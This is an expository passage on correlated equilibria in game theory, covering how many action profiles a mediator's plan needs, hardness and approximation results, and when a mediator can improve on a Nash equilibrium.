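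In a slightly simplified version of the argument, suppose the plan uses more profiles than the number of incentive constraints plus one. Then there is a non-zero change in the probabilities of these profiles that preserves their total and the left-hand side of every incentive constraint, because these conditions give fewer equations than unknowns. The entries of this change sum to zero, so some are negative. We move the probabilities in this direction until one reaches zero, then drop that profile and repeat.

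Every incentive constraint has the same slack under the short plan as under the long one, so if the players strictly preferred to obey the long plan, they also strictly prefer to obey the short one. At an extreme point, players often lack this strict preference, because tight constraints leave them indifferent between obeying and deviating.

In some games, the mediator needs far fewer profiles than the bound. Suppose ten players form five pairs, and each pair plays its own game of matching pennies. In equilibrium, each pair's four outcomes must be equally likely. The mediator can draw one of the four outcomes and use it for all five pairs. A player who hears "heads" still considers the opponent equally likely to have heard heads or tails, so everyone obeys, and the mediator needs only four of the 1,024 profiles.

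This works because all the pairs need the same odds. *Small-Support Approximate Correlated Equilibria* (Babichenko, Barman and Peretz, 2013) constructs a game with $n$ pairs that each need different odds. In pair $i$, the only correlated equilibrium has the two players choosing independently, each taking their first action with probability $2^{-i}$. The probability that a player hears a given action is the sum of the probabilities of the profiles containing it. So the list must include profiles whose probabilities sum to 1/2, profiles whose probabilities sum to 1/4, and so on down to $2^{-n}$. No list with fewer than $n$ profiles can produce all these sums. The game has $2n$ players, so a list that works exactly may have to grow in proportion to the number of players.

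Germano and Lugosi also consider games with only one correlated equilibrium, which must be a Nash equilibrium. If $k$ players with two actions each randomize independently, they use $2^k$ profiles. In a ten-player game with two actions each, the equilibrium can use at most 21 profiles, so at most four players randomize. (Rudov and colleagues have since reduced the limit to two.) If three or more players have the same number of actions, a unique correlated equilibrium can never use every profile. But Germano and Lugosi cite Noa Nitzan's result that, for any number of actions, the two-player games whose only correlated equilibrium uses every profile have positive measure.

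### Finding the shortest list is hard

The smallest support belongs to an extreme point, because every support is a union of extreme points' supports. But nobody knows a fast general method for finding it. Gilboa and Zemel (1989), in *Nash and Correlated Equilibria*, proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a game has a correlated equilibrium in which each player uses at most $k$ actions. A fast method for any NP-hard problem would give fast methods for a large class of other problems, including many in scheduling and routing, that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Babichenko and colleagues proved that finding the correlated equilibrium with the fewest action profiles is also NP-hard. Both results hold even for two-player zero-sum games.

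Their proof starts from a known hard puzzle. Given $n$ elements and a collection of three-element sets that together contain all of them, can we select sets so that each element appears exactly once? In the corresponding game, the row player picks a set and the column player picks an element. The column player pays 1 if the set contains the element and nothing otherwise. (Babichenko and colleagues use payoffs of 1 and −1. This does not change the incentives, but the row player's expected payoff is then not always positive, as their proof states.)

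The row player can secure a positive average payoff by picking a set at random, since every element is in at least one set. The sets in an optimal strategy must therefore cover all the elements, or the column player could pick an uncovered element and hold the payoff to zero. Covering $n$ elements three at a time takes at least $n/3$ sets, and exactly $n/3$ only if no two overlap. If such a selection exists, choosing among its sets with equal probability is optimal, because it wins with probability $3/n$ against every element, and the column player can prevent anything better by choosing among the elements with equal probability. So the optimal strategy with the fewest sets uses $n/3$ of them if and only if the puzzle has a solution.

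To extend this to correlated equilibria, let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the smallest numbers of actions in any optimal strategy of the row and column player. In a zero-sum game, a player who hears a recommendation must believe that the opponent is playing an optimal strategy. Each row the mediator uses therefore contains at least $r_2$ profiles in the support, so the mediator uses at least $r_2$ columns. Each of those columns contains at least $r_1$ profiles in the support, so the support has at least $r_1r_2$ profiles. Independent play of shortest optimal strategies uses exactly $r_1r_2$ profiles, so a shortest correlated equilibrium does too. Given any column in such an equilibrium, the conditional distribution over rows is a shortest optimal strategy for the row player, so finding a shortest correlated equilibrium would solve the puzzle.

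By the same argument, correlation never reduces the number of action profiles an equilibrium needs in a two-player zero-sum game. For example, every optimal strategy in the number-picking game uses at least two numbers, so every correlated equilibrium uses at least four pairs.

Gilboa and Zemel contrast this with finding the largest support, which linear programming does quickly. They also note that NP-hardness concerns the worst case and exact solutions. For a small game, the mediator can assign a 0-1 variable to each profile $a$, require $\mu(a)$ to be at most that variable, and minimize the sum of the variables with integer-programming software.

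### Allowing small gains from disobedience

A mediator may accept a plan that players could improve on slightly. Suppose all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. A deviation rule $f$ for a player assigns an action to each recommendation the player might hear. The gap of a distribution is the largest expected gain that any player can get from such a rule:

$$\operatorname{gap}(\mu)=\max_i\,\max_f\,\sum_a\mu(a)\,\bigl[u_i(f(a_i),a_{-i})-u_i(a)\bigr].$$

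A distribution is an $\varepsilon$-correlated equilibrium if its gap is at most $\varepsilon$. We can compute the gap without listing the many deviation rules by finding the best response to each recommendation separately and adding up the gains. In Aumann's game, the best deviation from the plan that puts 30%, 30% and 40% on (4,1), (1,4) and (3,3) has an expected gain of $0.4-0.3=0.1$. If we divide all payoffs by 4 so that they lie between 0 and 1, the gap is 0.025.

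Some authors limit only the gain from changing the response to a single recommendation. Babichenko and colleagues show that this condition is trivial to satisfy in large games. If the mediator spreads its recommendations evenly over 100 actions per player, each recommendation comes 1% of the time, so changing the response to one of them gains at most 1% of the payoff range on average. A player could still gain much more by changing the response to all of them.

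For two players with $N$ actions each, Babichenko and colleagues prove that a list of order

$$\frac{(\log N)^2}{\varepsilon^4}$$

is always long enough. They draw profiles at random from an equilibrium and give each draw the same probability. For any one deviation rule, the average gain in the sample is probably close to its true value, and the chance of a large error shrinks exponentially as the sample grows. The sample has to be accurate for every rule at once, so its size must grow with the logarithm of the number of rules. A player with $N$ actions has $N^N$ rules, which would require a sample of order $N\log N/\varepsilon^2$.

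To avoid this, Babichenko and colleagues sample from an approximate Nash equilibrium in which each player uses only about $\log N/\varepsilon^2$ actions. Such an equilibrium always exists. Only a rule's responses to those actions matter, so the logarithm of the number of rules falls to about $(\log N)^2/\varepsilon^2$. Dividing by another $\varepsilon^2$ for the accuracy of the sample gives the bound of about $(\log N)^2/\varepsilon^4$.

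The constants in the formula are so large that, for two players with 1,000 actions each and a gap of 0.1, it allows about 231 million profiles, although the game has only one million. The formula's value falls below the total number of profiles only when each player has more than about 20,000 actions.

### Why the list cannot be much shorter

Until recently, the best lower bound that showed how the length depends on $\varepsilon$ was of order $\log N/\varepsilon^2$, the square root of the upper bound. A mediator might therefore have been able to link many actions of each player with a short list of pairs. Soleymani, Jaillet and colleagues (2026), in *Settling the Support Complexity of Correlated Equilibria*, proved that this is impossible in the worst case. For large enough $N$ and every $k$ up to $\sqrt N$, there is a zero-sum game in which every distribution over at most $k$ profiles has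 a gap of at least

$$c\,\min\left\{1,\frac{\sqrt{\log N}}{k^{1/4}}\right\},$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. Setting the second term equal to $\varepsilon$ and solving for $k$ again gives order $(\log N)^2/\varepsilon^4$.

Suppose each cell of an $N\times N$ table contains $+1$ or $-1$, chosen by a fair coin toss. The row player wins the number in the chosen cell and the column player loses it. If the row player's recommendation leaves $s$ columns equally likely, a typical row averages about $1/\sqrt s$ above or below zero over those columns, but the best of the $N$ rows averages about $\sqrt{\log N/s}$. The column player has the same opportunity. The players' payoffs from obeying sum to zero, so their gains from deviating add up to the sum of their payoffs from the best deviations. To keep these gains near $\varepsilon$, the mediator has to leave each player uncertain among about $\log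 N/\varepsilon^2$ of the opponent's actions.

The counting is then the same as in the exact case. If each recommended row contains at least $s$ profiles, the mediator uses at least $s$ columns, and if each of those columns contains at least $s$ profiles, the list has at least $s^2$ profiles. Most of the full proof handles lists with unequal probabilities and shows that a single table rules out every short list. A random table does this with probability close to one, so such games typically need long lists. A reviewer pointed out to Soleymani and colleagues that an older construction by Ingo Althöfer gives $(\log N)^2$ for a fixed small gap, but without the dependence on $\varepsilon$.

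The two bounds match only for gaps between a constant multiple of $\sqrt{\log N}\,N^{-1/8}$ and a small constant. Even if that multiple were 1, each player would need about a hundred trillion actions for the range to reach down to a gap of 0.1. The theorem therefore shows how the worst case grows but gives no usable list length for a game of ordinary size. In many games the list is far shorter, and a pure Nash equilibrium needs only one profile.

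### Coarse equilibria and many players

In a coarse correlated equilibrium, players decide whether to follow the mediator before they hear its recommendation, so their only alternative is to commit to one fixed action. Two players with $N$ actions each have $2N$ such alternatives in total, and sampling gives an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium that uses on the order of $\log N/\varepsilon^2$ action profiles. For $N = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula of Babichenko and colleagues gives about 1,520 profiles instead of 231 million.

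Hide-and-seek shows where the difference comes from. One player hides in one of ten places, and the other looks in one place and wins 1 from the hider if the hider is there. In a correlated equilibrium, each player must consider the other equally likely to be in any of the ten places after every recommendation, so the mediator has to use all 100 profiles. A coarse correlated equilibrium needs only ten. The mediator sends both players to place 1 with probability 1/10. Otherwise it sends the hider to one of the other nine places, with probability 1/10 each, and the seeker to the next place, going from 10 back to 2. The seeker finds the hider one time in ten, the same as by always looking in one place. But a seeker told to look in place 4 knows that the hider is in place 3, and would look there instead if allowed to deviate after hearing the recommendation.

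With two actions per player, the two concepts differ little, since the gap is at most twice the largest gain from committing to a fixed action. Babichenko and colleagues asked whether a list of some fixed length could work in all such games, however many players there are. Balko, Grebík and colleagues (2026), in *Bolzano*, report that it cannot. The proof, by Martin Balko and T. Čížek with the help of an AI system called Bolzano, shows that if the profiles on the list are equally likely, some $n$-player games need at least order

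$$\frac{\log n}{\varepsilon^2\log(1/\varepsilon)}$$

of them, even for a coarse equilibrium.

The game divides its players into $s$ teams, and each player chooses $+1$ or $-1$. A team's sign is the product of its members' choices, so any member can reverse it. For every two teams, one player from each plays a private game in which one wins if the team signs agree and the other wins if they differ. Because either player can reverse their team's sign, neither can have a large advantage, so any two teams must agree in about half of the profiles on the list. For a list of a given length, only a limited number of sign patterns can satisfy this condition for every pair, so the list's length has to grow with the logarithm of the number of teams.

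### Making a short list in practice

When there are many players with few actions each, a mediator can usually find a correlated equilibrium with few action profiles using ordinary linear programming software. The simplex method ends at an extreme point, so its solution uses at most $2n+1$ profiles when each player has two actions. Other methods may stop in the interior of a face and return a solution with many more profiles, which the mediator can reduce with the procedure of Germano and Lugosi.

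Sampling at random from a correlated equilibrium is riskier. Babichenko and colleagues give an example in which two players play matching pennies and each also announces a number from 1 to $m$, which does not affect the payoffs. The mediator tells both players the same random number and chooses heads or tails for each independently, which is a correlated equilibrium. But if the mediator instead picks from a list of $m$ random draws from this equilibrium, about 37% of the numbers appear exactly once on the list. A player who hears one of these numbers can work out what the opponent was told, and one of the two can profit by deviating. Sampling works reliably for coarse correlated equilibria, because players cannot use this information.

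After shortening a list, the mediator should check the gain from disobeying each recommendation as well as the gap. With a gap of 0.01, a player could still gain 0.5 by disobeying a recommendation that comes 2% of the time.

A plan with many action profiles can still be easy to run. If two players each choose independently among 1,000 actions, the plan uses a million profiles, but the mediator needs only two random numbers. *On the Complexity of Computing Sparse Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2023) therefore measures the simplicity of a distribution by how many plans with independent choices it mixes with equal weight. By this measure, every Nash equilibrium has size one, however many action profiles it uses.

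## Deciding whether a mediator can improve on a Nash equilibrium

Players may settle on a Nash equilibrium without help, so a mediator is worth having only if it can do better. If the Nash equilibrium is not an extreme point of the set of correlated equilibria, a mediator can improve on it for almost any aim. In most two-player games, every Nash equilibrium is an extreme point. In games with more players, whether a Nash equilibrium is extreme usually depends only on how many players randomize.

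### Why extreme points settle the question

Let $W(\mu)$ be the value that the mediator places on a correlated equilibrium $\mu$. Suppose $W$ is linear, meaning that it is an expected value over action profiles, such as expected total payoff, expected revenue or the probability of a particular profile. If a Nash equilibrium $\nu$ is not extreme, then $\nu=\alpha\mu+(1-\alpha)\mu'$ for two different correlated equilibria $\mu$ and $\mu'$ and some $\alpha\in(0,1)$. Since $W(\nu)$ is the same weighted average of $W(\mu)$ and $W(\mu')$, at least one of the two is as good as $\nu$. If only one correlated equilibrium maximizes $W$, it cannot be $\nu$, so the mediator can do strictly better.

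The argument also works for convex aims, for which $W(\nu)\le\alpha W(\mu)+(1-\alpha)W(\mu')$. Rudov and colleagues give the example of a planner who values total payoff but dislikes unpredictable outcomes, and so subtracts the entropy of the distribution, a measure of how spread out it is. The argument fails for a planner who likes unpredictability. If a Nash equilibrium makes all profiles equally likely, it has the highest entropy of any distribution, whether or not it is extreme.

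Ties are the other exception. For example, a mediator that cares only about total payoff cannot improve on any equilibrium of a zero-sum game, because the total is always zero. But if we add a small random amount to the mediator's value for each profile, a Nash equilibrium that is not extreme has probability zero of being optimal.

Conversely, every extreme point is the unique best point for some linear aim. One such aim is to minimize the total slack in the constraints that are tight at the extreme point. This total is zero there and positive at every other correlated equilibrium, because no other point makes all of those constraints tight. For the coin-tossing equilibrium of Aumann's game, the total is $2(b+c-a-d)$, so minimizing it maximizes the total probability of (0,0) and (3,3).

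Few mediators would want that, because it treats a collision as just as good as both drivers yielding. The total payoff is 4 at the coin-tossing equilibrium and 16/3 at the no-collision point. A Nash equilibrium can therefore be an extreme point and still be a poor choice, so the mediator has to check it against their own aim.

### What two-player games allow

For two players, Evangelista and Raghavan (1996), in *A Note on Correlated Equilibrium*, proved that certain Nash equilibria are always extreme. Stein and colleagues report that Cripps (1995) proved the same result independently. Summaries sometimes extend it to all Nash equilibria of two-player games, which is too strong. Viossat uses a version of matching pennies with an extra column that shows why:

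| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

In every Nash equilibrium, the row player chooses each row with probability 1/2, and the column player gives Left and Middle equal probability. If the column player chooses each column with probability 1/3, every cell has probability 1/6. This equilibrium is not extreme because it is a mixture of two others, with weight 2/3 on the one where the column player never chooses Right and weight 1/3 on the one where the column player always chooses Right.

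Evangelista and Raghavan's theorem is that every corner of a maximal Nash set is also a corner of the set of correlated equilibria. Peeters and Potters define a maximal Nash set as a Nash subset that no larger one contains. The equilibria in a Nash subset are exchangeable, meaning that if $(p,q)$ and $(p',q')$ belong to it, so do $(p,q')$ and $(p',q)$. In the game above, the Nash equilibria form a single maximal Nash set, a line segment, so its two ends are corners of the set of correlated equilibria. *Nash Equilibria from the Correlated Equilibria Viewpoint* (1997), by Gomez Canovas, Hansen and Jaumard, gives another proof of the theorem using the theory of polyhedra.

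Almost all two-player games have finitely many Nash equilibria. In these games each equilibrium is a maximal Nash set by itself and is therefore extreme, so the test cannot be used to show that a mediator would improve on it.

A mediator may still be able to improve the players' payoffs. Evangelista and Raghavan give a game in which the payoffs of every Nash equilibrium are an average of other payoffs that a mediator can achieve. Lehrer, Solan and Viossat (2010), in *Equilibrium payoffs of finite games*, show that some two-player game has $U$ as its set of Nash payoff pairs and $P$ as its set of correlated equilibrium payoff pairs exactly when $U$ is a finite union of rectangles and $P$ is a polygon containing $U$ (points and line segments count as rectangles and polygons). A game can therefore have a single pair of Nash payoffs in the middle of a large polygon of correlated equilibrium payoffs.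 In the sixteen-cell game that Nau and McCardle credit to Aumann, the only Nash equilibrium is pure and therefore extreme, yet a mediator can raise both players' payoffs from 7 to 7.5.

### Three players who want to be different

With three players, a Nash equilibrium can fail the test without any coincidence in its probabilities. Suppose each player chooses 0 or 1, and receives a payoff of 1 if their choice differs from both of the others' and 0 otherwise, so at most one player can receive a positive payoff.

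Write $p_{011}$ for the probability that player 1 chooses 0 and the others choose 1, and so on. If player 1 is told 0, obeying wins when the others were both told 1, and switching wins when they were both told 0. The incentive constraint is therefore $p_{011}\ge p_{000}$. The other five constraints work the same way, and together they say

$$p_{000}\le p_{011},\,p_{101},\,p_{110},\qquad\quad p_{111}\le p_{100},\,p_{010},\,p_{001}.$$

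These constraints make it easy to split any correlated equilibrium into simple parts. We first subtract $p_{000}$ from the probability of each of the four profiles with an even number of 1s (000, 011, 101 and 110). The part removed is uniform over these profiles and has total weight $4p_{000}$. We then subtract $p_{111}$ from the probability of each of the four profiles with an odd number of 1s. The remainder is nonnegative and puts weight only on the six profiles in which one player differs from the other two.

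Every correlated equilibrium can therefore be written in exactly one way as a mixture of eight distributions. This makes the set of correlated equilibria a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle or tetrahedron, with these eight distributions as its extreme points. Six are pure, one for each profile with a winner. The other two are uniform, one over the even profiles and one over the odd profiles.

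The six pure extreme points are Nash equilibria, because the winner would lose by switching and neither of the others can win by switching. There is also a Nash equilibrium in which all three players randomize. If player $j$ chooses 1 with probability $q_j$, the advantage of 0 over 1 for player 1 is

$$q_2q_3-(1-q_2)(1-q_3)=q_2+q_3-1.$$

All three players are indifferent only if every pair of these probabilities sums to 1, so each must be 1/2. The resulting distribution puts probability 1/8 on every profile and is the midpoint of the two uniform extreme points, so the fully mixed Nash equilibrium is not extreme.

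Someone wins unless all three choices match, so the total payoff is $1-p_{000}-p_{111}$. This total is 3/4 at the fully mixed equilibrium and 1 at the pure equilibria. A mediator can split the total of 1 equally by choosing each of the six winning profiles with probability 1/6, which gives each player an expected payoff of 1/3 instead of the 1/4 from the fully mixed equilibrium.

### The number of players who randomize

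Rudov and colleagues prove that a regular Nash equilibrium is extreme if and only if at most two players randomize. A Nash equilibrium is regular if it meets two conditions. First, every action a player does not use is strictly worse for that player than the actions they do use. Second, the equations that make each player indifferent among the actions they use have a matrix of derivatives, taken with respect to the players' probabilities, whose determinant is nonzero. Under these conditions, a small change in payoffs moves the equilibrium only slightly.

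In the three-player game, the equations for the fully mixed equilibrium are $q_2+q_3=1$, $q_1+q_3=1$ and $q_1+q_2=1$. The coefficient matrix has zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere, and its determinant is 2, so the equilibrium is regular.

John Harsanyi proved in 1973 that all Nash equilibria are regular in a generic game. Here "generic" means that the property holds on an open, dense set of payoffs whose complement has zero volume. The theorem therefore applies to every Nash equilibrium of almost every game.

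**Directions that keep every constraint.** Suppose player $i$ uses $s_i$ actions in a regular Nash equilibrium $\nu$. The equilibrium is extreme unless there is a nonzero direction $\tau$ in which the mediator can move a short distance both ways, so that $\nu+\varepsilon\tau$ and $\nu-\varepsilon\tau$ are both correlated equilibria. Such a direction has to satisfy three conditions:

- It is zero on every profile that $\nu$ does not use, since otherwise one of the two moves would create a negative probability.
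- Its entries sum to zero, so that the probabilities still sum to one.
- It leaves every incentive constraint between two used actions unchanged. These constraints are tight, because players are indifferent among the actions they use, and any change would violate them in one of the two directions.

These conditions are enough. The constraints against switching to unused actions have slack by regularity, so they survive a small enough move.

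**Counting dimensions.** A direction has one entry for each of the $\prod_i s_i$ profiles in the support. It has to satisfy $1+\sum_i s_i(s_i-1)$ linear equations, so the number of independent directions is at least

$$\prod_i s_i-1-\sum_i s_i(s_i-1).$$

If $k$ players randomize over two actions each, this is $2^k-2k-1$.

| Players randomizing | Profiles in the support | Equations | Independent directions, at least |
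|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| 5 | 32 | 11 | 21 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 21 | 1,003 |

The number of independent directions is also the dimension of the face whose relative interior contains $\nu$. In the three-player game, this face is the edge joining the two uniform extreme points, so its dimension is 1, which equals the lower bound.

**The polygon inequality.** The count can fail if one player uses many more actions than the others. With supports of four, two and two actions, for example, it gives $16-17=-1$. But regular equilibria cannot have such lopsided supports, because they satisfy

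$$s_i-1\le\sum_{j\ne i}(s_j-1)\qquad\text{for every player } i.$$

The name comes from geometry, where the numbers $s_i-1$ can be the side lengths of a polygon only if none is greater than the sum of the others. To make player $i$ indifferent among $s_i$ actions, the other players must satisfy $s_i-1$ equations, and they have $\sum_{j\ne i}(s_j-1)$ probabilities to adjust. Regularity makes the equations' derivatives independent, so there cannot be more equations than adjustable probabilities. With supports of four, two and two actions, making the first player indifferent would require the other two to satisfy three equations with two probabilities. Such an equilibrium can exist by coincidence, but a small change in payoffs destroys it.

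The inequality also rules out regular equilibria in which exactly one player randomizes, but the three-player game has irregular ones. If player 1 chooses 0 and player 3 chooses 1, player 2 cannot win and may toss a coin. The resulting Nash equilibrium is the average of two pure ones, so it is not extreme even though only one player randomizes.

**Three or more players randomizing.** Write $x_i=s_i-1$ for the players who randomize. With three of them, the count of directions equals

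$$1+\sum_i(x_i-1)\Bigl(\sum_{j\ne i}x_j-x_i\Bigr)+(x_1-1)(x_2-1)(x_3-1).$$

Each $x_i$ is at least 1, and the polygon inequality makes the middle bracket nonnegative, so the count is at least 1.

With four or more, start from the case where everyone uses two actions and then enlarge the supports. Treated as a function of continuous variables, the count changes with $x_i$ at the rate

$$\prod_{j\ne i}(1+x_j)-(2x_i+1).$$

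The expanded product contains 1, the sum of the other $x_j$, and the sum of their pairwise products. With at least three other players, the sum of the pairwise products is at least the sum of the $x_j$, so the whole product is at least $1+2\sum_{j\ne i}x_j$. By the polygon inequality, this is at least $1+2x_i$. The count never falls as the supports grow, so it is at least $2^k-2k-1$.

When exactly two players randomize, the polygon inequality implies that they use the same number of actions, $m$. A direction is then an $m\times m$ table that has to satisfy the row player's equations in every row. Regularity makes $m-1$ of the equations for each row independent, so their solutions form a line. The column player's equilibrium probabilities lie on this line because they make the row player indifferent, so every row is a multiple of them. By the same argument, every column is a multiple of the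 row player's probabilities. The whole table is then a multiple of $\nu$. Its entries must sum to zero, so the multiple is zero, which leaves no direction to move in and makes the equilibrium extreme. A pure equilibrium is also extreme, because a distribution that puts probability one on a single profile is not a mixture of any others.

When pairs play separate games of matching pennies, the mediator's extra freedom comes from linking the pairs' draws. Each pair's equilibrium is still extreme in its own game, and no one's expected payoff changes. But linking the draws can change how often all the coins match, which some mediators may care about.

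Regularity can be hard to verify, but when three or more players randomize, the proof uses only two of its consequences: unused actions are strictly worse, and the supports satisfy the polygon inequality. Both hold if all players have the same number of actions and use all of them. So if such a game has at least three players, none of its fully mixed Nash equilibria is extreme.

This remains true if the game is symmetric and the mediator must treat all players alike. With two actions, a symmetric distribution is determined by the probability that exactly $k$ players choose action 1, for each $k$ from 0 to $n$. An extreme symmetric correlated equilibrium puts positive probability on at most three values of $k$, while a fully mixed Nash equilibrium puts positive probability on all $n+1$, which is at least four.

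Stein and colleagues point to an older example with a much shorter proof. John Nash analysed a three-player poker game whose payoffs are rational numbers but whose only Nash equilibrium uses irrational probabilities. When the payoffs are rational, so are the probabilities at every extreme point of the set of correlated equilibria, so this equilibrium cannot be extreme.

Equilibria with many randomizing players are common in economic models. Rudov and colleagues mention voters who randomize over whether to bear the cost of voting, people who each hope that someone else will volunteer, and firms that randomize their prices to avoid being undercut. In the pricing example, an improvement for the firms may be collusion at their customers' expense.

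### Raising the total payoff

The theorem guarantees an improvement only for aims without ties, and total payoff might be tied in every available direction. Rudov and colleagues prove that this does not happen in a generic game. If more than two players randomize in a Nash equilibrium of such a game, some correlated equilibrium has a strictly higher total payoff, and the same is true of any weighted total with fixed positive weights. The payoffs of such a Nash equilibrium are not an extreme point of the set of correlated equilibrium payoffs.

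The proof adds a bonus to each player's payoff that depends only on the other players' actions. Such bonuses leave the set of correlated equilibria unchanged but alter the total payoff. If the total is constant along a direction $\tau$, a small bonus can usually make it vary, and the mediator can then raise it by moving along one of $\tau$ and $-\tau$.

No such bonus can break the tie if $\tau$ sums to zero over each player's actions whenever the others' actions are held fixed. The directions with this property have dimension $\prod_i(s_i-1)$ if everyone randomizes, and there are none if someone does not. In a game with four or more players, at least three of whom randomize, a regular equilibrium always has other directions. For example, if there are four players and all of them randomize, at least six independent directions remain after setting aside those with this property.

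The difficult case is a three-player game in which everyone randomizes. In the game where players want to be different, the only direction adds probability to the even profiles and subtracts it from the odd ones. Changing one player's choice turns an even profile into an odd one. Moving in this direction leaves every player's payoff at 1/4. The mediator can instead raise the total payoff by moving towards a pure equilibrium, but a bonus can remove this option.

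Suppose each player also gets a bonus of 1 whenever the other two make the same choice. The eight extreme points are unchanged. At a pure equilibrium, exactly one player gets the bonus, so the total payoff rises from 1 to 2. At the fully mixed equilibrium, each player has an even chance of the bonus, so the total rises from 3/4 to 9/4. The two uniform extreme points also give 9/4. The fully mixed Nash equilibrium now gives the highest total any mediator can achieve, although it is not an extreme point.

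By the theorem, almost any small change in the payoffs breaks this tie, but the gain is then small too. The theorem guarantees that an improvement exists but gives no information about its size.

### Making everyone better off

A higher total payoff may leave some players worse off. Rudov and colleagues show that every player can gain if more players randomize. In a generic game with $n$ players, if at least $8+\log_2 n$ of them randomize in a Nash equilibrium, some correlated equilibrium gives every player a strictly higher expected payoff.

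A mediator can improve more objectives at once when more players randomize. If $k\ge3$ players randomize in a regular Nash equilibrium, the equilibrium lies in the relative interior of a face of the correlated equilibrium set, and this face has dimension at least $2^{k-3}$. The mediator can therefore improve up to $2^{k-3}$ generic linear objectives simultaneously.

To make everyone better off, a mediator must raise all $n$ players' payoffs at once. These $n$ objectives are not arbitrary, because the same payoffs also determine the incentive constraints, so the proof has to show that the objectives still behave like generic ones. Rudov and colleagues construct one suitable game for every allowed combination of support sizes, then use an algebraic argument to extend the result to almost all games. The construction requires each player's incentive constraints to involve separate profiles, which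 they show is possible when at least twelve players randomize.

The proof gives a stronger result than the formula suggests, because when at least twelve players randomize, the earlier count of directions only needs to be at least $n$. Twelve players with two actions each give at least $4{,}096-25=4{,}071$ directions, so twelve randomizing players are enough in a generic game with up to 4,071 players.

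| Players in the game | Randomizing players needed by the formula | Randomizing players needed by the direct count |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 18 | 12 |
| 1,000,000 | 28 | 20 |

The theorem does not apply to games with fewer than twelve players. A mediator may still be able to make everyone better off in these games, as in the original version of the three-player game, but the mediator has to check the particular payoffs.

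Rudov and colleagues contrast this with a 1986 result by Pradeep Dubey. In a generic game, if every player randomizes in a Nash equilibrium, some distribution over action profiles is better for everyone. But the players may not be willing to follow it. In Aumann's game, both drivers would prefer (3,3) with certainty to the coin-tossing equilibrium, but no mediator can arrange that outcome.

### Why Nash equilibria usually lie on the boundary

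Nau, Gomez Canovas and Hansen (2004), in *On the geometry of Nash equilibria and correlated equilibria*, proved a theorem that holds for any number of players. As Brandenburg and colleagues restate it, if the polytope of correlated equilibria has full dimension and at least one player's payoff depends on their own action, every Nash equilibrium lies on the polytope's boundary.

To see why, take two actions of that player that give different payoffs against some choice by the others. If both have positive probability in the Nash equilibrium, the player is indifferent between them, so the incentive constraint between them is tight. If one has probability zero, so does every profile that includes it, and the nonnegativity constraints on those profiles are tight. Either way, the Nash equilibrium satisfies with equality a constraint that other points of the polytope satisfy strictly, so it lies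 on the boundary.

Lying on the boundary is a much weaker condition than being extreme. In the three-player game, the polytope has seven dimensions and the fully mixed equilibrium is in the middle of one of its edges. In the original version, the points of this edge are exactly the correlated equilibria with the lowest total payoff.

The exception arises when the polytope has less than full dimension, because a Nash equilibrium can then lie in its relative interior. In tight games, where every incentive constraint holds with equality in every correlated equilibrium, some Nash equilibrium always lies there. The exact condition is slightly weaker. The game must be what Viossat calls pre-tight, which requires equality only for the constraints between actions that can occur in a correlated equilibrium. For example, if we add a third column to matching pennies that always gives the column player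 −1, the game is pre-tight but not tight, because the column player strictly prefers not to use that column.

Nau and colleagues showed that a Nash equilibrium can lie in the relative interior of the correlated equilibrium polytope only if the game is pre-tight, meaning that the incentive constraints between actions played in some correlated equilibrium are tight in every correlated equilibrium. A point in the relative interior gives all of these actions positive probability. If it is a Nash equilibrium, players are indifferent among these actions, so the constraints between them are tight at that point. A constraint that is tight at a point in the relative interior is tight at every point of the polytope.

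Viossat proved the converse. Every pre-tight game has a Nash equilibrium that uses all the actions that can occur in a correlated equilibrium and makes all other actions strictly worse. Any constraint that is tight at this Nash equilibrium is tight at every correlated equilibrium, so the Nash equilibrium lies in the relative interior of the set of correlated equilibria.

A dual vector can show that a game is tight, so there is no need to compute the game's correlated equilibria. The vector must move each player from every action to every action, including the original one, with positive probability. In matching pennies, suppose both players ignore the mediator's recommendations and choose by tossing a fair coin. At every profile, one player's gain from doing this alone is 1 and the other's is −1, so the gains sum to zero. This plan is therefore a dual vector with the required property, and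 the game is tight.

Two-player zero-sum games are pre-tight, and so are games with only one correlated equilibrium. In a two-player pre-tight game, the mediator cannot give the players any payoffs they could not get in a Nash equilibrium. After every recommendation, a player expects the same payoff from obeying as from playing any fixed action $t$ that can occur. Averaged over recommendations, the player's payoff is therefore what $t$ would earn against the opponent's overall mix of actions. This holds for every such $t$, and switching to an action that cannot occur does no better, so the two players' overall mixes form a Nash equilibrium with the same payoffs.

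In the number-picking game of Stein and colleagues, for example, the Nash equilibrium in which both players choose independently and uniformly from 1, ½, −½ and −1 lies in the relative interior of the set of correlated equilibria. A mediator can change how often the players choose particular pairs of numbers, but not their expected payoffs.

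## Recognising games in which a mediator has little or no choice

If a game has only one correlated equilibrium, a mediator has nothing to choose. Every game has a Nash equilibrium, and every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, so the only correlated equilibrium must be a Nash equilibrium, which the players could reach without help. In some other games, the mediator can choose among many distributions, but each player's expected payoff is the same under all of them.

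### Games with a single correlated equilibrium

In matching pennies, a row player who wins when the coins match and is told to play heads obeys only if the column player is at least as likely to have heard heads as tails, so $p_{HH}\ge p_{HT}$. The other three incentive constraints complete a circle:

$$p_{HH}\ge p_{HT}\ge p_{TT}\ge p_{TH}\ge p_{HH}.$$

All four probabilities are therefore equal, and the mediator has to put 1/4 on each cell.

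For larger games, two linear programs can determine whether there is only one correlated equilibrium. The first finds any extreme point, for example with the simplex method. The second maximises the total slack, over all correlated equilibria, in the constraints that are tight at that point. If the maximum is zero, every correlated equilibrium makes those constraints tight, and the extreme point is the only distribution that does so, so it is the only correlated equilibrium. If the maximum is positive, the game has others.

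In some classes of games, we can tell that the mediator has no choice without computing the set of correlated equilibria. An action is strictly dominated if some other action, or a mixture of other actions, gives the player more whatever the others do. Take the incentive constraints for switching from the dominated action to each action in the mixture, and add them up using the mixture's weights. The sum must be at least zero, but every payoff difference in it is negative, so the dominated action must have probability zero. We can then delete the action without creating new equilibria, because a player who would gain by switching to it would gain even more by switching to some action in the mixture. If repeated deletion leaves a single profile, the game is dominance-solvable, and that profile is its only correlated equilibrium.

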